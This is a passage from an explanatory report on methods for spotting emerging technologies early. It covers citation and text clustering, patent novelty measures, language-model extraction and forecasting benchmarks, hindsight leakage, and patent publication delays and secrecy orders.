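On average, a topic first emerged in the data 2.3 years after its most cited paper or the outside event behind it. Iron-based superconductors appeared in the year they were discovered. Graphene oxide nanosheets appeared in 2010, six years after the most cited paper. Cloud computing also appeared in 2010, although Amazon had been renting out computing power since 2006. A real scan would probably have been slower, because the team ran the direct-citation clustering once over all 15 years, so papers from 2008 to 2010 helped shape the clusters from which it chose the topics for 2007.

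Small and colleagues had no accepted list of emerging topics to compare theirs with, so they checked it against the work of prize winners. Of 11 winners of the then-new Breakthrough Prize in Life Sciences, 10 had worked in clusters with a positive score and 5 in clusters that made the top 25. Of 51 winners of the older Lasker Award, 25 had worked in clusters with a positive score and 4 in the top 25. The winners did better than other authors with similar topics and citation counts, but the team did not consider the evidence conclusive or statistically significant.

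Analysts can also apply citation methods to patents that nobody has cited yet. Breitzman and Thomas (2015), in *The Emerging Clusters Model*, looked for "hot" patents, often old ones, that had suddenly attracted many citations. They then grouped the newest patents that cited these hot patents. Without using any later information, they identified 6,593 clusters for 2007 to 2010, with about eight patents in each. Han and Magee (2017), in *Testing the science/technology relationship by analysis of patent citations of scientific papers*, compared these clusters with the 71 scientific topics and found a statistically significant but weak connection. A patent cluster sometimes emerged before the related scientific topic, but usually did not.

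### How cluster size changes what looks new

Anyone who clusters documents has to decide how finely to divide them. For direct citation, Xie and Waltman describe two settings, resolution and minimum cluster size. Raising the resolution produces more clusters, and the software merges any cluster below the minimum size into another.

Suppose researchers publish about 1,000 battery papers a year, and a few of them begin to work on a new electrolyte:

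| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All battery papers | 1,000 | 1,025 | 1,100 |
| Papers on the new electrolyte | 5 | 20 | 80 |

At a low resolution, the software produces one battery cluster that grows by 7% in the third year, and the analyst ignores it. At a higher resolution, the electrolyte papers form their own cluster, which quadruples each year and goes to the top of the list. At an even higher resolution, the 80 papers split into eight clusters of ten. Each may be too small for the analyst to tell growth from chance, or the software may merge them into older clusters because they fall below the minimum size.

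A high resolution can also make an old topic look new. Authors mostly cite recent work, so papers from the last three years tend to have more links with one another than with papers from a decade ago. If the software splits the topic by age, the newer papers look like a topic that began three years ago.

No single cluster size suits every technology, because technologies differ in size. Small and colleagues' 84,000 clusters held about 210 documents each on average, or 14 a year. Clusters that small can isolate a narrow research problem but are far too small to show a broad change such as the spread of machine learning through medicine.

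### Grouping documents by their words

Text methods can group documents that have no citations in common. The one that bibliometric researchers use most is Latent Dirichlet Allocation, or LDA. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Suppose that in one topic "electrode" has a probability of 2% and "prosthesis" 0.1%, while in another "electrode" has 0.1% and "prosthesis" 3%. A paper that is 70% the first topic and 30% the second should then contain them at these rates:

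electrode: 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 1.43% of words

prosthesis: 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 3% = 0.97% of words

The software works backwards from the documents, searching for topics and mixtures that make their words likely. Papers D and E from the earlier example could share a topic despite their different names for the sensor, because both discuss electrodes, pressure and stretching. A paper can also belong to several topics, whereas co-citation methods assign each paper to only one, as *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) points out.

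The analyst has to choose the number of topics in advance. Choosing too few makes the topics very broad, and choosing too many produces near-duplicates. Preparing the text can also remove the terms the analyst is looking for. Xie and Waltman applied LDA to 433,642 papers on heart disease and related subjects from 2010 to 2020. They extracted phrases with a dictionary built from standard medical subject headings and expert knowledge, then kept only single nouns from the rest of the text. Unless the dictionary already contained "pulsed field ablation", a recent treatment for irregular heartbeat, only "field" and "ablation" would have remained.

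Xie and Waltman compared their topics with citation clusters of the same papers and found little overlap. Few topics had more than a third of their documents in the same cluster, and few clusters had more than a third of theirs in the same topic. The topics reflected society's needs, which could be useful to policymakers, while the clusters reflected small communities of researchers who cite one another. Xie and Waltman don't think either is the correct map of the field. Two competent teams scanning the same papers could therefore produce quite different lists of new topics.

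LDA ignores word order and has no information about which words are similar in meaning. More recent methods use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. BERTopic, a popular tool of this kind, uses a language model to convert each document into an embedding. It then compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions and finds dense groups of documents, each of which becomes a topic. The grouping determines the number of topics, though the analyst can set a minimum topic size. Xie and Waltman cite studies in which users found such topics harder to interpret than LDA's.

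Embeddings can place an abstract about "touch skin" near one about "pressure film" even if the two share few words. But searching for dense groups makes the newest topics harder to find. BERTopic's standard clustering step leaves isolated documents out of every topic, and these may include the first three or four papers on a new technology.

### Predicting which ideas researchers will combine

Citation clusters and topic models both need existing documents about a technology, but link prediction tries to identify a research topic before anyone has written about it. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022) extracted a list of concepts from 143,000 papers on artificial intelligence. It made each concept a point in a network and linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both.

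The organisers of the 2021 Science4Cast competition gave entrants a network of concepts as it stood in 2017 and asked them to predict which unlinked concepts would appear together by 2020. The network had 64,719 concepts, or about 2.1 billion possible pairs (Valente, 2022, *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power*). Entrants also had the 2014 network and could train their models on a sample of pairs whose 2017 outcome they knew (*Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts*, 2022).

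A simple method counts the neighbours that two concepts share. If "graph network" and "protein folding" both link to "attention" and "molecule", they share two neighbours. A refinement called resource allocation adds up 1 divided by each shared neighbour's number of links, so a neighbour linked to 10,000 concepts adds only 0.0001, while one linked to five adds 0.2. Lu won the competition with a blend of decision trees and a neural network, described in *Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (2022).

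This approach can give very early warning, but it has limits as a scanning tool. It predicts new links between concepts already in the network, so it would miss a technology whose central idea is new. A model can also score well by predicting that widely used concepts, which gain new links all the time, will gain more. The competition counted a prediction as correct once two concepts had appeared together in a title or abstract, whether or not anything came of the work.

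### New words in patents

In *Natural language processing to identify the creation and impact of new technologies* (2021), Arts, Hou and Gomez looked for the patents that first described a technology. They processed the titles, abstracts and claims of about 6.3 million US patents granted from 1969 to 2018. For each patent filed since 1980, they counted the words that no earlier patent had used. They also counted pairs of words that no earlier patent had used together, even if the two words were not adjacent. Chenming Hu's patent for the FinFET, a transistor design with a raised channel, was the first to use "finfet", and 3,238 later patents repeated the word.

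New word pairs in patents can help a scan find a technology before it has a name. Jaap Haartsen's original patent for Bluetooth doesn't contain that word, because three companies agreed on it only in 1996. The patent introduced pairs such as "radio" with "piconet", a small ad hoc wireless network, and 109 later patents used that pair. But 80% of patents introduce at least one new pair, most new pairs never occur again, and Haartsen's were a few among hundreds of millions when he filed.

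To test their measures, Arts and colleagues collected 259 patents linked to honours such as the Nobel Prize. They matched each to a patent from the same year with similar wording, then had a statistical model sort the award winners from the controls. Using the number of new word pairs, the model identified 73% of the award patents, compared with at most 65% for older novelty measures based on patent classes and citations. Guessing would identify 50%. The model also used each patent's length, class and filing year, and it identified 61% even with measures that had no real connection to the awards, so new word pairs added about 12 percentage points.

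The test also had equal numbers of winners and controls, which no real scan does. The model's precision was 65%, which implies that it wrongly accepted about 39% of the controls. If one patent in 1,000 is a breakthrough, then among 100,000 patents the model would catch 73 of the 100 breakthroughs and raise about 39,000 false alarms. Ordinary patents may be easier to reject than controls chosen for their similarity to winners, but even a tenth of that error rate would produce more than 50 false alarms for every breakthrough caught.

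Arts and colleagues point out that attorneys may invent jargon to make an application look more original. They dropped words that occur in only one patent in the database, which removes many typos. Someone scanning this month's patents can't do that, because a word that only one patent has used so far may be a typo or a new term that will spread, as "finfet" did.

### Unlike earlier patents, like later ones

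Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, dispense with individual words and compare whole patents. They reason that an important patent differs from those before it and resembles those after it. Using more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010, they calculated:

importance = total similarity to patents filed in the next 10 years ÷ total similarity to patents filed in the previous 5 years

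A hypothetical patent with a total similarity of 50 to earlier patents and 200 to later ones scores 4, which is 200 divided by 50. A patent in a busy, established field might have a total similarity of 200 to earlier patents and 400 to later ones, and would score 2.

Similarity here is the cosine between two patents' weighted word counts, but ordinary TF-IDF weights would undervalue pioneering patents. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use "alternating current". TF-IDF calculated over the whole period would give the phrase little weight because so many later patents used it. Kelly and colleagues therefore calculate each word's rarity only from patents granted before the earlier one in the pair. If 9 of some 380,000 earlier patents had used the phrase, its weight would be ln(380,000 ÷ 10), or 10.5. If 50,000 of 5 million patents had used it by 1990, its weight would be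 4.6.

Kelly and colleagues checked the measure on about 250 historic patents, which ranked on average at the 74th percentile of all patents. By citation counts, they averaged the 54th percentile, partly because the US patent office didn't record citations consistently before 1947. After the team adjusted for the year of each patent, the averages were close, at the 78th percentile by the measure and the 75th by citations. The measure ranked the patents for pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

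Arts and colleagues tried a similar ratio with five years on each side, and it did not distinguish award patents from their controls. The controls had similar wording and came from the same year, so this was a harder test than ranking against all patents. The choice of text model may matter too. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics*, found that modern language models, including some trained on patent classification codes, match people's judgments of patent similarity much better than TF-IDF does.

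The ratio can't be calculated when an invention is new, because its numerator depends on patents that don't exist yet, and a better text model would not change that. For a patent filed in 2020, the ten-year window closes in 2030. Kelly and colleagues also tried a one-year window. Patents with high scores collected more citations in later years than patents with mid-range scores that were in the same class and were granted to the same owner in the same year. An analyst could therefore learn something from the score after a year, but by then other inventors have already begun to file similar patents.

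## What do language models add, and can they see ahead?

An importance score that depends on later patents can't help with an invention made last month. A large language model might, because it adds information from outside the corpus. It is trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and in doing so learns a good deal about science and technology. Foresight teams use these models to extract the technologies that documents mention, to score documents for promise, and to forecast directly from what the models learned in training. People can check an extraction against its source document, but scores and forecasts are claims about the future, which are much harder to test fairly.

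### Extracting technologies and the links between them

Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs*, used a small language model to extract "triples" from 278,625 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) on computing and machine learning, and from 9,793 US patent applications that mention large language models in the title or abstract. A triple is two terms joined by a verb, such as "transformer / rely / attention mechanisms". Millions of triples form a network in which the terms are points and the verbs are links.

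The team wanted a method that would run on modest hardware, so it compared three small open models with older rule-based software on 15-line passages. Human labellers found an average of 8.1 triples per passage, and the rule-based software found 3.9. The best model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, found 15.3 when its prompt included a few examples. Training it further on the hand-labelled passages made it worse, and only 30% of its output then followed the required format.

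To catch invented terms, Sternfeld and colleagues looked for each extracted term in the original passage, allowing for small differences in spelling. The check failed for 7.9% of the model's triples, compared with 7.2% of those written by people, so the model made up very little. The check doesn't show whether the model linked the terms correctly, though, and some of the extra triples may be worthless.

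The team then filtered out triples such as "works / demonstrate / superior performance". It dropped terms that were rare, common in ordinary books, or spread evenly across all fields of research. The rarity filter counted uses only in papers up to the end of 2023, although the data ran to the end of 2024. It would therefore delete a term made up entirely of words coined in 2024, which is just what someone scanning for new technologies would want to see.

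Extraction can still leave one technology listed under several names. The team tried to merge these names using embeddings, but found them unreliable for specialist terms. It compared spellings instead, which would not merge names as different as "touch skin" and "pressure film".

After grouping the terms into topics, the team measured how far two topics, A and B, were converging:

overlap = triples about both A and B ÷ triples about A, B or both

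Suppose 200 triples in one year concern document retrieval and 300 concern chatbots, including 50 that concern both. The overlap is 50 of 450 distinct triples, or 11%. If the counts later reach 400, 600 and 200, the overlap is 200 of 800, or 25%. If all three counts had doubled, the overlap would have stayed at 11%, so general growth in a field doesn't look like convergence.

Many overlaps between technologies rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and several were falling again by 2024. The overlap between conversational agents and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, was still rising. Sternfeld and colleagues named both as emerging transformative technologies as of the end of 2024. From the patents, they picked out coding models and on-device speech recognition.

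These are sensible choices, but most people in the field could have made them without the network. Retrieval-augmented generation had been named in 2020, and the team built its list of topics from 4,182 papers that mention large language models, which were already widely considered important. Sternfeld and colleagues did not check the named technologies against later events and leave that to future research. For now, the work shows that a cheap model can turn a very large corpus into a searchable map of a field that the analyst has already chosen.

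Patents using these terms surged in mid-2024, about a year and a half after the preprints did. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, which may explain much of the delay.

### Scoring papers for later use

A research funder might prefer a model that picks out the papers worth following up. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (Tao, Thelwall and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 107,615 biotechnology papers published between 1980 and 2015. In April and May 2026, the team gave GPT-5-mini, Qwen-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 each paper's title and abstract, and details such as its authors, year and funding. The models scored each paper in several ways, and the team compared the scores with the number of patents that had cited the paper.

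In one method, a language model rated five features that should make a paper useful to inventors, such as whether it describes a technique that somebody could implement. In another, the model scored the paper's technological impact ten years after publication from 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini's ten-year score matched the patent citations best. Papers that scored high on it were 10.6 times as likely as a random paper to be among those most cited by patents. If one paper in 200 is heavily cited by patents, about 5 in every 100 high-scoring papers will be, and the rest will be false alarms.

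The five-feature rating gave high scores to 89% of the papers that patents cited most, but it gave high scores to many papers overall. The ten-year score was more selective and identified 56% of the papers that patents cited most.

Real scans would be harder than this test. Tao and colleagues collected every paper in their search that a patent had cited, but only 20,000 of the 463,573 that no patent had cited. As a result, about 85% of the papers they collected had a patent citation, compared with about 20% of all the papers in the search. They adjusted the correlations for this, but an analyst scanning everything would still have to sort through far more papers that no patent had cited.

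Accuracy also varied by field. The correlation between score and citations was 0.49 in pharmacology but 0.06 in business and management. A few sources, such as the *Chinese Bulletin of Life Sciences*, had average scores above 40 but almost no patent citations. Tao and colleagues suspect that the models respond to technical vocabulary and mentions of applications. If so, authors could raise their scores by rewriting their abstracts to include more of both.

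### When the training data contain the outcome

A more serious problem is that the models' training data may include what happened after a paper was published. Suppose a model in 2026 is given the abstract of the 2012 paper that showed how to program the CRISPR system to cut DNA at a chosen place. Its training data probably included thousands of later articles about gene editing, the companies founded on it and the Nobel Prize it won, so the model could give the paper a high score without any ability to judge promise.

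This is a form of hindsight leakage, in which information from after the test date reaches a method that is supposed to predict. Small and colleagues could have removed the mild version in their citation clusters by rerunning the clustering on the earlier papers alone. Nobody can remove the leakage this way from a trained language model, because what it learned from later documents is spread across billions of parameters. Instructing the model to answer as if the year were 1995 doesn't remove any of that information.

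Tao and colleagues acknowledge that leakage could have inflated their results, particularly for prominent papers. The scores worked best at picking out the papers that patents cited most, which are also the ones that later documents are most likely to discuss. This pattern is consistent with leakage, but it would also appear if the best papers were simply the easiest to recognise. The study can't separate the two explanations, and Tao and colleagues call for tests that exclude later information.

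The cleanest way to prevent a model from relying on remembered outcomes is to test it only on events after its training data end, known as its cut-off. However, this leaves little time for outcomes to emerge. Tao and colleagues allowed at least ten years for patent citations to build up, and a model whose training data end in 2025 would be long obsolete by 2035. Researchers can instead train a model only on documents from before some past date, which allows a long test but usually means using a smaller and weaker model. They can also compare a model's accuracy before and after its cut-off, because a sharp fall suggests that it was remembering. Finally, they can publish forecasts now and wait to check them, which is the slowest option.

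### Codes that draw together before they meet

In *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict which technologies inventors will combine. Patent offices label each patent with International Patent Classification codes, which sort inventions by technical field. Fenoaltea and colleagues define a new combination as the first time two codes appear on the same patent, and they use a method called TechToken to look for signs that one is about to occur.

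They started with BERT, a language model from 2018, and added a new word, or token, to its vocabulary for each of about 7,200 codes. They then trained it on patent titles and abstracts followed by the patents' codes, hiding some words and codes for the model to guess. To guess a hidden code well, the model has to learn what kind of language goes with it. Each code therefore has a separate embedding in every patent that carries it, which reflects how that patent uses the technology.

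To compare two codes, TechToken calculates the cosine similarity between every embedding of one and every embedding of the other, and averages the highest 1%. If one code appears in 200 patents and the other in 100, there are 20,000 comparisons, and the result is the average of the top 200. Using only the closest matches helps with codes that cover many uses. Most patents under an adhesives code may have little to do with surgery, but a few may describe glue for closing wounds.

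Fenoaltea and colleagues found that pairs of codes that first appeared together in 2023 were already more similar than random pairs in 2006, and had become more similar since. They describe this as a signal nearly 20 years ahead. But they selected those pairs because the codes had appeared together in 2023. An analyst in 2006 would have seen many similar pairs without knowing when, if ever, each would first appear together.

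Their main test avoids this by scoring all the pairs that had not yet met and then checking which did. To exclude accidental meetings, they compared the number of patents that shared two codes with the number expected if offices had assigned codes at random:

z = (observed − expected) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose two codes each appear on 100 of 100,000 patents. By chance, they would share about 0.1 patents, so 5 shared patents give a z-score of about 15. If the codes appear on 1,000 and 2,000 patents, they would share about 20 by chance, so 25 shared patents give a z-score of only 1.1. The team counted the pairs with the highest z-scores as real combinations. In one version of the test, these were about 1,000 of 20 million possible pairs.

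In the strictest version, the team calculated similarity from patents published between 2019 and 2023 and checked the predictions against patents published in 2024. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real combination scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that did not combine. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| TechToken | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1, trained further on patents | 0.83–0.86 |
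| BERT for Patents, trained further | 0.75–0.77 |
| BERT for Patents | 0.68–0.73 |

The ranges depend on how strictly a real combination is defined. TechToken easily beat a Llama model about 25 times its size, which suggests that giving the codes their own tokens helps more than using a bigger model.

An AUC of 0.94 means that, on average, 6% of the other pairs outrank a real combination, or 1.2 million out of 20 million. Some real combinations may rank near the top, where an analyst would look, but Fenoaltea and colleagues report no precision figure for the first hundred or thousand pairs. The method is a good filter but may not yet give a usable list.

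The test is fairly well protected against leakage. Fenoaltea and colleagues give two different end dates for their training patents, 2005 and December 2023, but both come before the 2024 patents used in the test. Because patents are published after a delay, though, many of the 2024 patents were filed before the end of 2023. The model may therefore be partly detecting combinations that inventors had already made but that were not yet public, which would still be useful to a scanner.

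TechToken can only join things that already have a label, as in the link-prediction competition on AI concepts. It also misses new combinations within a single code.

### Asking models what science will do next

The most direct use is to ask a general-purpose model what is coming. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test of this called CUSP. They collected 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026, mostly results published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* or in popular lists of AI papers. They turned these into 17,429 questions of four kinds:

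- Yes/no questions ask whether a particular result will appear by a given date.
- Multiple-choice questions describe a problem and ask which of four approaches will solve it.
- Open questions ask for a method, which another model marks out of 10.
- Date questions ask for the month in which the result will become public.

Wu and colleagues removed names and acronyms introduced in the source papers so that a model could not recognise a discovery by its later name. The scores below are for events after each model's cut-off.

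| Model | Cut-off | Yes/no (chance 50%) | Multiple choice (chance 25%) | Open (out of 10) | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 49% | 79% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan 2025 | 53% | 70% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jul 2024 | 48% | 59% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Jun 2024 | 53% | 47% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | Dec 2023 | 45% | 43% | 3.5 | 4 months late |
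| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | 52% | 53% | 3.3 | 26 months late |

The models were good at choosing the right approach from four options but poor at coming up with it themselves. GPT-5.4's proposals were detailed and feasible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how well they matched the method that later worked. A scanning team doesn't get a list that includes the answer, so the open-ended questions are closer to its situation.

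On the yes/no questions, no model did much better than tossing a coin. The scores in the table average a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose answer is "no", so always answering "no" would score 50%. Wu and colleagues point out that always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time (on 3,656 of the 6,411 questions), but comparing the models' scores with that figure is unfair to the models because it isn't averaged in the same way.

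More puzzlingly, the models did no better on events before their training cut-offs. The four models tested on such events scored between 48% and 50%, even though their training data could have included the results. This suggests that the questions may not mainly measure foresight, because if they did, hindsight should have raised the scores.

The way the team made the questions probably explains this. Each "yes" question describes a published finding. Each "no" question is the same finding with a detail that another model altered, for example by adding a condition that isn't in the paper's abstract. One source paper reports that interactions between metal atoms dominate the effects of oxide supports in certain catalysts. The altered question was whether a method will show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. GPT-5.4, with full access to the web, found the paper and answered "yes",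 which counted as wrong because the abstract mentions no such size, although nobody had shown that the altered claim was false.

The four models that Wu and colleagues tested with unrestricted web search scored only between 58% and 78% on the yes/no questions. Scores that low with search available mean that the questions mostly test how carefully a model compares details.

The "yes" questions have a different problem. One asks whether researchers will show, by December 2025, that a certain kind of compound makes morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no" on the grounds that this exact finding was unlikely to appear by then. That was reasonable, because thousands of equally specific findings were possible and the question exists only because this one was published.

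The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could foresee a technology. But better performance was possible on some of the questions: when Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 AI events, the people got 73% of the yes/no questions right, against 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, the people took part after many of the events had happened, so they may have had some hindsight. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any event they recognised, but that would not remove a general sense of how fast AI had moved.

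The date questions are more informative because their answers are on record. All six models tended to give dates that were too late. The same happened on a question asked before the outcome was known. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, was 79.6%, and the team asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in one month, sooner than any model had predicted. A ministry that relied on these dates would tend to prepare too slowly.

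Leakage can also greatly inflate scores on the date questions. A forecast that names the right month scores 1, and one that is seven months out scores 0.5. On events after its cut-off, GPT-5.4 scored 0.24 without web search and 0.31 when it could search only for material from before the cut-off. With unrestricted search it scored 0.75, more than double the score with restricted search, because it could often find the published result.

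### Level with professionals on other questions

Tests on general questions give very different results. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots compete with professional forecasters. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professionals (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 about 94% of the time, so the teams were statistically indistinguishable. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professional team by 12 points.

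A second test, ForecastBench, gave a similar result. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its organisers reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. They had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison involves some extrapolation.

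Results on ForecastBench and CUSP differ partly because the systems differ. The leading entry on ForecastBench breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current news and combines the forecasts of several models, while the scores in the CUSP table come from single models without search. AI companies have also released stronger models since GPT-5.4, the newest model Wu and colleagues tested, and those might do better on CUSP.

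The questions differ even more. Wilson (2026) analyses the spring tournament in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster can get close by adjusting figures from previous quarters for recent news, but a laboratory result that nobody has produced before has no earlier figures to start from. The tournament's questions also resolved within months, while scanners often look a decade ahead.

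In both kinds of test, someone else had already chosen what to ask about, so neither result shows that forecasting bots could draw up a ministry's list of technologies to watch. A ministry could still reasonably use the bots to estimate when a technology on its list will reach a milestone.

### Letting the model choose the topic

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, came closer to testing that ability. They divided recent machine-learning papers into 52 topics and tested each at 12 monthly dates from July 2024 to June 2025, for a total of 624 cases. In each case, a model received material from papers up to that date and proposed five research ideas. A second model compared these ideas with papers on the topic from roughly the next four months and counted a hit if at least one idea matched a paper closely enough in problem and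 method.

GPT-4.1 got a hit in 49% of cases when given up to 20 recent abstracts, and in 76% when given a one-paragraph summary of recent papers instead. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, did better with both, at 57% and 95%.

It would be surprising if the small model were better at predicting the future of machine learning. Li and colleagues had a sample of 832 forecasts rated without reference to whether they had come true, and the Qwen2.5 models' ideas were rated broader. Broad ideas are easier to match to later papers, and each case had 313 later papers on average. For example, a forecast that researchers will find ways to make chatbots more accurate is bound to come true. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of Qwen's lead came from this breadth. Some of the lead may be real, since it survived a stricter matching rule under several of the ways of supplying the papers.

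Leakage is possible here too, because giving a model only old papers doesn't remove newer ones from its training data. A hit means only that somebody wrote a paper on the idea within four months, which is a much weaker test than whether the technology mattered.

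## What do patents reveal late, or never?

Any horizon scan can find only what someone has written down and someone else has released. The effects of both limits are clear in patents, because the law sets what a patent must contain and, in most cases, when the public may read it.

A patent record gives the dates of first application, publication and grant, the names of the inventors and the owner, and the invention's classification codes. It also lists the earlier patents and papers that the applicant or the examiner cited. An analyst can therefore count inventions by year, company, country or field without reading the patents. US law also requires the text to be detailed enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention, as Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*.

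Patent filings contain clues about what rivals are doing, but the clues arrive late, and some never arrive. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, an opinion piece by Keller (2026), describes the filings as the world's largest open-source intelligence database, meaning one that anybody can search for such clues. Figures in *Patents highlights*, from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, imply that offices around the world received about 3.7 million applications in 2024.

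### From first filing to finished report

The usual 18 months between first filing and publication are only part of the delay. For the Joint Research Centre's 2024 list of weak signals, Eulaerts and colleagues searched the spring 2023 edition of PATSTAT, a worldwide patent database that the European Patent Office releases twice a year. If a German company had first applied for a patent on a new battery part in July 2021, its application would normally have been published around January 2023. Even if that edition included it, the list would have reported it in 2024 at the earliest, at least two and a half years after filing.

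| Date | Event | Months since first filing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | The company files in Germany | 0 |
| July 2022 | Its deadline passes for filing abroad and keeping the original date | 12 |
| January 2023 | The patent office publishes the application | 18 |
| Spring 2023 | The European Patent Office releases the new edition of PATSTAT | about 21 |
| 2024 | The Joint Research Centre runs its searches | 30–41 |
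| Early 2025 | The Joint Research Centre publishes its list | about 43 |

Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so the newest ordinary filings in an edition released in April 2023 dated from October 2021 at the latest. They were about 40 months old when the list came out, and probably a few months older, since it takes time to compile an edition. The edition contained none of the applications that followed ChatGPT's release, because patent offices only began to publish those in about May 2024.

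The delay can also make a growing technology look like a dying one. In this invented example, first filings double every year, and an analyst searches in January 2023:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filings | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Visible to the analyst, by filing year | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Visible to the analyst, by publication year | 0 | 50 | 150 | 300 |

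Only applications filed by June 2021 are public. If the analyst sorts them by filing year, the technology seems to stall in 2021 and vanish in 2022. This shortfall in the latest periods is called truncation. Sorting by publication year removes the false collapse, but the 300 documents published in 2022 reflect inventors' activity between mid-2020 and mid-2021.

The choice of date also affects activeness, which for the 2024 list was the share of documents dating from 2021 to 2023. Suppose researchers had written ten papers and filed ten patents a month on some device since January 2016. The paper data ran to June 2023, so 30 of the 90 months of papers are recent and the activeness is 33%. If the analyst dates patents by filing, only 10 of the 70 months of patents in the data are recent and the activeness is 14%. The device therefore looks more active in papers than in patents, although researchers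 produced both at the same rate.

Generative AI is a recent example of growth that patents revealed late. More patent families on it appeared in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous ten years combined, according to Kangxin's *WIPO Report Shows GenAI Patent Applications Tripled in Two Years* (2026), a law firm's account of a WIPO study. (A patent family is the set of applications filed in different countries for one invention.) Most of the documents published in those two years would have had first filing dates between mid-2022 and mid-2024, but readers learned of the increase in August 2026.

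The wait also depends on the country and the applicant's choices. US applicants who don't intend to file abroad can ask the patent office to publish nothing until it grants the patent, so their inventions can stay hidden for longer than 18 months. A new centre in China's Xiongan New Area expects to cut approval of high-tech patents from 15 months to three, according to Ma (2026), in *China's newest IP office to cut hi-tech patent approval times 'by 70%'*. Patents approved that quickly become public more than a year before most applications filed on the same day. An analyst who compares the latest counts for two countries could therefore conclude that one is more inventive when its patent office is just faster.

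### Inventions with no patent

A company can often do better by keeping an invention secret than by patenting it. In 1994 the economists Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories at American manufacturers about how they protected their inventions. In most industries, firms relied least on patents and most on secrecy and on reaching the market first.

The survey is more than 30 years old, but part of the reasoning behind its answers still holds. A rival can buy a drug, analyse it and copy the molecule, so the drug's inventor needs a patent. But nobody can work out from a sheet of glass exactly how the factory cooled it, and a patent would disclose the method. Dang and Motohashi note in *Patent statistics* that patents protect drugs, chemicals and electronics better than most other things. A patent scan will therefore tend to find more new molecules than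 new ways of making them, even if firms invent both at the same rate.

Some inventions don't qualify for a patent. The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such", although an applicant can often patent a program that solves a technical problem. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make the idea patentable. China's patent office revised its examination guidelines from January 2026, adding worked examples for AI applications, according to SLW, a US law firm. When the rules change, the number of software patents can change even if people write the same amount of software. Attorneys also respond to such changes by describing a program as part of a device, which may put the patent under a different classification code.

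Governments keep some patent applications secret. The US patent office screens applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends those that might threaten national security to the military or another agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. The mildest orders restrict exports but allow the owner to disclose the invention for ordinary business, while the strictest treat the application as classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. An order can cover an invention that a private person made and owns.

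The yearly figures below come from Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The total reached 6,543 secrecy orders by the end of fiscal 2025, and private inventors received 18 new orders that year, according to the patent attorney Hansen (2026) in *Your patent sucks*. In 2024, the Navy requested 168 of the new orders and the Air Force requested 113.

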